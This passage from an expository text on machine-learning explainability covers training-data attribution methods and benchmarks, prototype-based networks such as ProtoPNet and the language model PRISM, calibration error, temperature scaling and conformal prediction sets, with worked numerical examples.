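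The idea comes from *Datamodels* (2022), which fits scores directly to the outputs of models trained on random subsets. That approach does very well on the test but can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. TRAK did about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation, while earlier influence estimates did much worse on neural networks. TRAK's result benefited somewhat from tuning, because Park and colleagues chose its cutoff for small scores by maximising the same measure on the models they had trained.

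Random halves of the training data are also poorly suited to checking a specific claim. If 50 documents state a fact, nearly every random half contains between 15 and 35 of them. The model will probably learn the fact each time, so variation in how many of those documents it sees will have little effect on its output. A method could score well across many inputs and still fail to find the documents behind one widely repeated fact.

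### Invented facts as ground truth

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this case, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which fine-tunes a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts. These facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data, so the documents that state them are the only possible source.

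In one task, the documents teach new functions, each of which always returns the same value. In the other, they teach arbitrary rules for sending objects to queues, such as where to send a stalled vehicle. The test questions use wording that none of the documents contain. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N.

Yu and colleagues then varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero, regardless of the number of documents per fact. On the queue task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

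BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that does not use the model, did well throughout. Each invented function has a unique name, which gave BM25 an advantage, and Yu and colleagues say future benchmarks should remove this shortcut. But the result also shows that the gradient methods missed links that were plainly visible in the text.

Part of the fall could accurately reflect leave-one-out influence. When 49 other documents teach the same fact, deleting one should make very little difference, so the true effect is hard to separate from noise. But this does not explain why irrelevant documents rank higher. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the methods score individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time.

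### Log-odds gradients and the top tokens

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is half the size of the gradient of that token's log-odds. At 0.99 it is a hundredth of the size. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. The document's score then averages them with every other token in the text.

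Yu and colleagues made two changes: they computed gradients from the log-odds, and they averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tried each change separately on gradient similarity, using the function task with 50 documents per fact and distracting documents:

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

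Together the changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all settings, for the six methods to which both applied.

Yu and colleagues remove the factor (1 − p), which Koh and Liang had defended. In logistic regression, this factor gives surprising examples more influence, and Koh and Liang showed that leaving it out overstated the influence of many training images. It belongs in the influence function for a model trained on cross-entropy. Without it, the score less accurately measures the effect of a small change in an example's weight at the end of training, but it may better indicate which documents the model first learned the fact from.

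Yu and colleagues also tested the change on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They deleted the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents that mattered more. At the largest number of deletions, log-odds gradients increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

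Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction. Users would also have to guess how many tokens to keep, since real data come without known answers. Yu and colleagues tested only single-token answers.

### Models retrained without a chosen property

CATT adds invented facts to a model that has finished its main training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on ordinary text. For a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they trained one model on the full text and another after removing every sentence they could find that contained the property. They studied only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences were a plausible cause of the right answer. The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained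 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

On average, influence scores were higher for the sentences with the property than for the rest. The top ten sentences for a given question were much more mixed. The highest share of them that had the property, for the best of three methods, was:

| Property | Example | Highest share with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There is/are" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% |
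| Word order in certain questions | "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | A city and its country | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | A city and its country | 26% |

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

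These shares may understate how well the methods found the cause. The facts filter also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two names, if that name was not too common, so some sentences counted as misses were among those whose removal had made the model forget the fact. But the shares come from a favourable ranking, which ordered sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. Someone explaining a real output usually doesn't have both versions. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well enough.

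K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, did best on grammar. TrackStar, which estimates the Hessian from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly, matched the best method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed. They also had few facts, because filtering lowered accuracy on the supported facts by only three to four points.

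### Influence and similarity

An influential training example does not have to look like the input. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised a particular photograph of a fish. In the classifier that compares raw pixels, a training image's influence fell steadily with its distance from the photograph. In the neural network, some of the most helpful training images were photographs of dogs, which showed the model what a fish does not look like.

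The difference is systematic. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents on seven language models and five tasks. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with rankings by embeddings, the lists of numbers that other models use to represent the meaning of a text. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that practitioners should not use one kind of method as a substitute that takes less compute than the other. They did not test which ranking better predicts the effect of retraining.

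So a system that displays similar training examples needs a different justification. Prototype models have one because they predict by comparing the input with learned examples. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the similar texts retrieved by their language model, Steerling-8B, influenced its predictions.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

If influence scores predict the effect of changing an example's weight, then reweighting the top examples should change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four language models and one behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage or discourage the behaviour, then retrained the models with those examples either deleted or doubled in weight. The effects were small and unstable,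 and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help.

Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions but rewrote the answers, either to decline or to attempt a reply. This moved the behaviour in the intended direction more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, although they had failed to predict the effect of the specific intervention they are meant to describe.

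Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, and that evidence about one is not evidence about another. They describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, in which deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Penalising particular tokens within the documents worked much better.

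### Randomness between training runs

Developers start training from random parameters and show the model its examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the score for an input varies more between runs than it changes when one example is removed, retraining once without that example cannot show how it affected the score.

Suppose the lender's score for an applicant typically varies by 1 percentage point between training runs, and deleting one loan shifts it by 0.01 points on average. To reduce the random error in each average to 0.01 points, the lender needs 10,000 runs with the loan and 10,000 without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the rule that halving the error takes four times as many models.

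*f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK also change with the order of the training data. In one example, a training point scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared late. Critics conclude that a single example's influence on a neural network has no stable value for an estimate to match.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that leave-one-out influence is noisy but still valid. They treat a training set as determining a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as how much that distribution changes when the example is removed. Li and colleagues define influence as the change in the average output, but the spread of outputs can change too. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction only modestly but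 made the predictions of different runs disagree much more. A method based only on the average would have ranked that point below another.

This definition of influence is precise, but checking it takes a lot of computation, and it leaves open whether influence functions estimate influence well. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they do not, because they treat every stage of training as if it had the same parameters and the same Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer with a proof that does not require the loss to have a single minimum. They track the exact sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight through every step of training. This sensitivity approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat, under conditions that include a suitably shrinking step size and convergence to a minimum. In their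 experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. Developers of large language models generally stop training long before such convergence.

Averaging also changes what an explanation describes, from the one model that scored the applicant to the models that training could have produced. The average is the right quantity for deciding which data to buy, remove or pay for, because those decisions concern models not yet trained. Park and colleagues point out that the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between random seeds. If another seed would have given the applicant a different score, no list of past loans can fully account for the one they received.

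## Explaining a prediction by similar cases and prototypes

People often justify a judgement by comparing the current case with earlier ones. A loan officer may point to past applicants with similar records who defaulted, and a birdwatcher may say that a bird has a sparrow's head. A machine learning system can also display similar cases, but its design determines whether those cases influenced its prediction.

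| Design | What makes the prediction | What the displayed cases can be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar stored cases | The whole prediction, once the measure of similarity is fixed |
| Twin system | An opaque network, while a separate system looks up the cases | Which inputs the network treats alike |
| Prototype layer | A network that adds up its similarity to learned prototypes | The last step, from similarity scores to the output |

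### Deciding by the nearest cases

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and looks up the k most similar ones for each new input. If k is 10 and seven of the ten past loans most similar to a new application ended in default, the classifier estimates the applicant's risk of default at 70%. The ten loans are a built-in explanation, because once the classifier has found them, it uses nothing else to calculate the risk.

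The lender can also work out the effect of deleting a loan without retraining. If it deletes one of the seven defaults, the eleventh most similar loan takes its place. The risk stays at 70% if that loan also ended in default, and falls to 60% if the borrower repaid. Deleting any single loan outside the ten most similar doesn't change the risk. For this classifier, then, the similar cases are also the influential ones, which is not generally true of neural networks.

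The explanation depends heavily on the measure of similarity. A lender that records income in dollars and debt in thousands of dollars will choose neighbours almost entirely by income. For photographs, developers usually measure the distance between a neural network's internal representations, because comparing raw pixels works poorly. The neighbours still determine the prediction, but a reader cannot see why the network represents those photographs similarly.

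### Pairing an opaque network with a case-based twin

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed leaving the network as it is and adding a second system that explains its predictions with cases. This "twin" searches the network's training data for similar examples, using weights taken from the network so that the search emphasises the features that influence the network's predictions.

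*The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) reports 21 earlier twin systems. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that Nugent and Cunningham built in the mid-2000s for blood-alcohol data. They fitted a local linear model around each case, much as LIME later did, and used its coefficients to weight a nearest-neighbour search.

Most methods for finding similar examples compare activations, the numbers inside the network. As *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains, Kenny and Keane instead compare contributions:

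cᵢ = hᵢ × wᵢ

Here hᵢ is an activation and wᵢ is the weight that connects it to the predicted class. Suppose a bird classifier has one activation for a hooked beak, with a weight of 2 for the predicted species, and another for blue sky, with a weight of 0. The new photograph has activations of 3 and 5, photograph A has 3 and 0, and photograph B has 0 and 5. If we compare activations, B is closer, at a distance of 3 against 5 for A, so the nearest photograph is the one with the same sky. If we compare the contributions wᵢhᵢ, the sky has no effect because its weight is 0. A then matches exactly because it has the same beak activation, and B is 6 away.

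In Kenny and Keane's tests, the contribution method did best at finding neighbours that matched the network's predictions. This is weak evidence that the twin reaches its predictions in the same way as the network. Two systems can predict the same label in different ways, and weighting features by their contribution to the predicted class already favours neighbours from that class.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* describes a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 1. The twin retrieved a training image of a 1 that resembled the 6. A user can learn from this that the network represented the two images similarly in the features that count towards "1". As with any similar example, the resemblance does not show that the retrieved image caused the error.

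### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the comparison into the network itself. Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. Each of the 49 lists represents a patch of the photograph.
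2. The network measures the distance d between every patch and every prototype. A prototype is a learned list of the same length, and each species has ten.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype: s = max log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]. The maximum is over the 49 patches, and ε is a small positive number. The score is close to 0 for a distant patch and large for a near-identical one.
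4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each species.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity score of 6.499 with one of that species' prototypes, and its wing had a score of 4.392 with another. If both scores had a weight of 1, together they would add about 10.9 to the logit for that species. The reader sees each patch beside the training patch it resembles.

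Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its convolutional layers and prototypes together. The training loss has two terms besides the usual classification loss. One pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the photographed species, and the other pushes the photograph's patches away from other species' prototypes. During this stage, the weights in step 4 stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others.

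The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the network's exact representation of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the patch can be displayed as an accurate picture of the prototype. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a gull".

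Chen, Li and colleagues tested six versions of ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird. Accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Two versions beat the ordinary version of the same network, and the other four fell short by at most 3.5 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, so the scores and weights faithfully describe the final step. However, the reader sees pairs of pictures rather than lists of numbers, and to learn something true from them has to assume that the network scored the two patches as similar for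 reasons a person would recognise, and that the highlighted patch of the photograph produced the score. Researchers have found that both assumptions can fail.

### Patches that only the network finds similar

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the first assumption in both directions. They first added noise to photographs, too faint for a person to see, to move a prototype's best match to an arbitrary place. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph and the stomach in the altered one.

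They ran this test on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if they could move any of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded with 99.5% of the photographs for one ProtoPNet and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

The display was still accurate in a narrow sense, since the network did give the stomach a higher similarity score. But a reader would be wrong to take a high score to mean that the patch looks like a head.

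Few users will meet noise designed to fool the network, so the other experiment matters more in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. One network's accuracy was 80.19% when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, but 44.75% when they were left uncompressed. The network had learned to use the traces, but its explanations showed ordinary pairs of bird parts and gave no useful sign that it had.

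This could happen whenever the classes in a dataset come from different sources, such as scans from different hospitals. Compressing a random half of the photographs during training largely removed the gap (74.70% on compressed test photographs and 76.32% on the originals). But a developer would have to suspect the problem first, and the prototypes would not have revealed it.

### Highlights that miss the evidence

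ProtoPNet draws its highlight by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. The method treats each grid position as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, each position usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph, so a score that appears to come from a bird's head may partly depend on the background.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, devised a test for this. For each photograph, they find the highest-scoring prototype and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then alter only the pixels outside the box, choosing changes that lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the box contained everything the score depended on, the score could not change. They report four measures:

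- The activation change is the share of its score that the prototype loses: [ s(x) − s(x′) ] / s(x), where x′ is the altered photograph.
- The location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- The rank change is how many additional prototypes of other classes now score higher than this one.
- The accuracy change is the fall in the model's accuracy.

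*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on this benchmark using the bird photographs. TesNet is related to ProtoPNet but measures similarity differently, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. ProtoViT and InfoDisent are used here with transformer networks, which relate all parts of an image to one another.

| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
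|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7%, 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9%, 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2%, 84.9% |

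ProtoPNet's top prototype lost almost a quarter of its score although no highlighted pixel had changed. InfoDisent's top prototype kept its score and location, but many rival prototypes overtook it and accuracy fell by 16 points. Pixels outside the highlight therefore still decided many of InfoDisent's predictions, which measuring only the top prototype's score or location would miss.

### Redesigns

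Sacha and colleagues tried to correct the misalignment during training. Their method passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They also add noise or grey rectangles to random parts of the training photographs. These changes improved all four models they tested, ProtoPNet the most, but the second pass made training take about 40% longer.

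ProtoQuant keeps a pre-trained network frozen and learns a codebook, a fixed set of prototypes, by moving each one towards the patches closest to it. It then trains only a final layer with no negative weights. Its rank and accuracy changes are the smallest in the table. The near-zero activation change for its transformer version is harder to interpret, because ProtoQuant scores prototypes relative to each other for each patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prototype that matches a patch much better than the others stays close to 1 unless another prototype matches the patch almost as well. The transformer version's highlight still moved by 20.3%, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to the way current methods draw highlights.

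Another way to draw the highlight is to trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) do in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. This accounts for the area each grid position depends on, but the highlight is then a feature attribution for the similarity score and needs the same tests as any other feature attribution.

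Hiding the rest of the photograph gives a stronger guarantee. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, first cut the image into parts with a segmentation model. Their network then matches each part to a prototype without access to the other pixels, so those pixels cannot directly affect the match. It also computes each prototype's internal representation from the prototype's own picture, so the representation cannot contain anything that the picture lacks. However, the segmentation model processes the whole photograph, so where it cuts could carry information about the hidden parts. Training also requires labelled concepts, such as "grey hair".

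A single prototype can also represent several different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in PIP-Net, which has no separate prototype vectors and illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches that score highest on it. Some of these sets mix throats with heads of different colours. The method copies such a prototype and trains one copy on each group of patches, with nearly all the rest of the network frozen. Users can choose the groups. PIP-Net predicts with the new prototypes, so the split changes the model itself rather than only making its explanations more plausible.

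### PRISM, a language model with prototypes

All these models choose among a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. ProtoPNet gives each prototype a weight for every species. Doing the same for every token would take more than 800 million weights with 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this in PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling). An ordinary language model ends by multiplying its final hidden state z, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a matrix W that yields a logit for each token. PRISM first rewrites z in terms of prototypes pᵢ, which are learned lists of the same length. Each prototype's activation aᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and pᵢ, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the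 same direction. PRISM keeps only the highest few activations and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. The residual r is what remains of z:

r = z − Σ aᵢpᵢ

The logits ℓ are then

ℓ = Wz = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

Wpᵢ is a fixed list of how much prototype i raises or lowers each token's score. In one example, the model predicts the missing word in a children's story, where something broken can be fixed with a little ___. One prototype, for common phrases, mostly supports "bit". Another supports "help", "work" and "fix", and a third supports "love" and "care". A reader can look up how many points each prototype contributed to any candidate token and which training passages activate that prototype most.

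The equation alone proves little. Because r is defined as whatever is left over, the sum is exact for any set of vectors, even random ones. Whether it explains anything depends on how small the residual's role is and whether the prototypes correspond to recognisable text. PRISM's training loss therefore has four parts:

L = L_CE + λ₀L_REC + λ₁L_R1 + λ₂L_R2

- L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token.
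- L_REC is the average squared length of the residual, so it rewards the model for expressing more of z through prototypes.
- L_R1 pulls each prototype towards the closest hidden state in the current batch of training text.
- L_R2 pulls each hidden state towards its closest prototype.

The λs set the weight of each part. Without the last two terms, the prototypes could be directions that resemble no actual text. In a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories, adding these two terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state from 0.179 to 0.987. The cross-entropy loss barely changed (1.2435 against 1.2513).

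Ley and colleagues also measured how much the loss rises when they remove either part of the sum. Specificity here is the average rank of the correct token in the active prototypes' lists, weighted by each prototype's contribution. A lower value is better.

| Active prototypes per token | Rise in loss without the residual | Rise in loss without the prototypes | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
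| 16 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 0.364 | 8.533 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |

The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the residual also matters. With 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raises the loss from about 1.25 to 1.89, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between). Allowing more active prototypes makes the residual matter less but gives the reader a longer, vaguer list.

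### What PRISM costs in accuracy

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models of the same size on 10 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over seven multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% |
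| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% |

PRISM stays within 2.5 points of the ordinary model throughout. However, guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks, so the largest gap is about a sixth of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM matched the ordinary model's average only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. The largest PRISM trained at 97.3% of the ordinary model's speed, so the extra computation per token is small. These models are small by current standards, and it is unknown how PRISM would compare with an ordinary model at the scale of leading systems.

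### What PRISM leaves unexplained

Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM has no projection step. Its prototypes are cluster centres, each close to many hidden states but not necessarily equal to any of them. Ley and colleagues did not want to tie a prototype to one example, because the same context can have many reasonable next tokens. The training passages shown beside a prototype therefore illustrate the kind of text that activates it but are not part of the calculation. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes the prototypes' short names from a summary of this evidence, so the names need separate checking.

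PRISM also places its prototypes only at the output, so they explain how the final hidden state becomes logits, apart from the residual, but not how the earlier layers produced that state. A reader can learn that a prototype for medical imaging supported the word "scan", but not which earlier words activated that prototype or how.

Changing the prototypes changes what the model writes. Ley and colleagues identified 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them while the model generated text. Another language model rated the amount of sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the rating for text quality stayed almost the same (1.010 and 1.003). Because the suppression subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, the result shows that the prototypes can effectively control the model's output, but not what the model would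 write if they were simply removed.

The link to training data is the least tested part of PRISM. PRISM makes influence estimates much faster because it can store a short record of active prototypes for each training token. In one test, it took about 1/470 as long as EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. Ley and colleagues checked how much its rankings overlap with EK-FAC's, but they did not test the rankings by retraining models without the top-ranked passages. They leave that experiment to future work and point out that full retraining could also change the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active.

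## Reporting confidence as probabilities and prediction sets

PRISM can display the prototypes that raised the logit for "scan", but the display doesn't show how often such predictions are right. The model's own probability may seem to answer that question. A classifier computes it from its logits with a formula called the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Here zⱼ is the logit for answer j, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The formula gives positive numbers that sum to 1, but it does not ensure that 90% of the answers with p = 0.9 are right.

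Training can make a network overconfident. Once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident about them. That confidence carries over to new inputs, on which it makes more mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but much too confident. During one stretch of training, a similar large network's error on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them rose. Deeper and wider networks were generally less well calibrated, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

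### Expected calibration error

To measure the expected calibration error (ECE) on real data, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 200 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution |
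|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.05. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10 and may matter more to someone who acts only on the confident answers.

Averaging within a bin can hide calibration errors. For example, a bin might hold 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 98% confidence, of which 44 are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its gap is zero, although the model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second.

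A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A lending model that predicts the overall default rate for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which applicants are more likely to default.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained model's probabilities by dividing all its logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training. The order of the logits stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

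If the 200 answers above are to yes-or-no questions, the best T is about 1.54. It lowers the 90% confidence to about 81% and the 60% confidence to about 57%, and the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The answers at 60% were calibrated before and are now slightly underconfident, because the same T applies to both groups.

Guo and colleagues found that one number was usually enough. Their results included:

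| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Photographs, 200 bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

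A more flexible method, which lets every logit affect every other, raised the first network's ECE to 25.49% because it had thousands of parameters and overfitted the small held-out set.

### Groups that the average hides

The lender's model gives a 70% risk to several kinds of applicant. Suppose that 100 applicants receive this score, and that 70 of them default:

| Group | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate | Gap from 70% |
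|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 90 | 66 | 73% | 0.03 |
| Self-employed | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.30 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall but overstates the self-employed applicants' risk by 30 points. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it gives two applicants with the same logit the same score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a predictor is calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a particular medical history.

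Multicalibration is a stronger requirement than calibration because it requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. One measure of it is the highest ECE of any group, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls maxECE. It is 0.30 for these 100 applicants.

Small groups also produce false alarms. Even if self-employed applicants with this score had a true default rate of 70%, a group of ten would have four or fewer defaults about 5% of the time, so a tester who checks many groups will find some that look miscalibrated by chance. *MCGrad* (2025) therefore measures the size of a miscalibration separately from the strength of the statistical evidence for it. A tester may also fail to think of the right groups. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searches the space of inputs for regions where the confidence is wrong, without needing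 a list of groups.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. For a plant app with a 10% error rate and 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training, it works as follows:

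1. Run the model on the 99 photographs and score each one as s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct plant. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. Call this 90th smallest score q.
4. For a new photograph, include every plant whose probability is at least 1 − q.

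Suppose q is 0.85, so a plant needs a probability of at least 15% to be included in the set. If the model gives poison oak 60%, poison ivy 25%, maple 10% and bramble 5%, the set is poison oak and poison ivy. If it gives poison oak 97%, the set contains only poison oak.

The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct plant. This is true however good the model is. Even a model that outputs random noise gets 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of its sets contain the right answer, but its sets are too large to be useful.

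### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of 99 photographs and possible new photographs. A developer has only one set of 99, and its coverage may be higher or lower than the average. The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so coverage of 86% or 94% would not be surprising. With 1,000 cases, coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes.

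The guarantee also does not mean that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing the right plant. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, their coverage is still exactly 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

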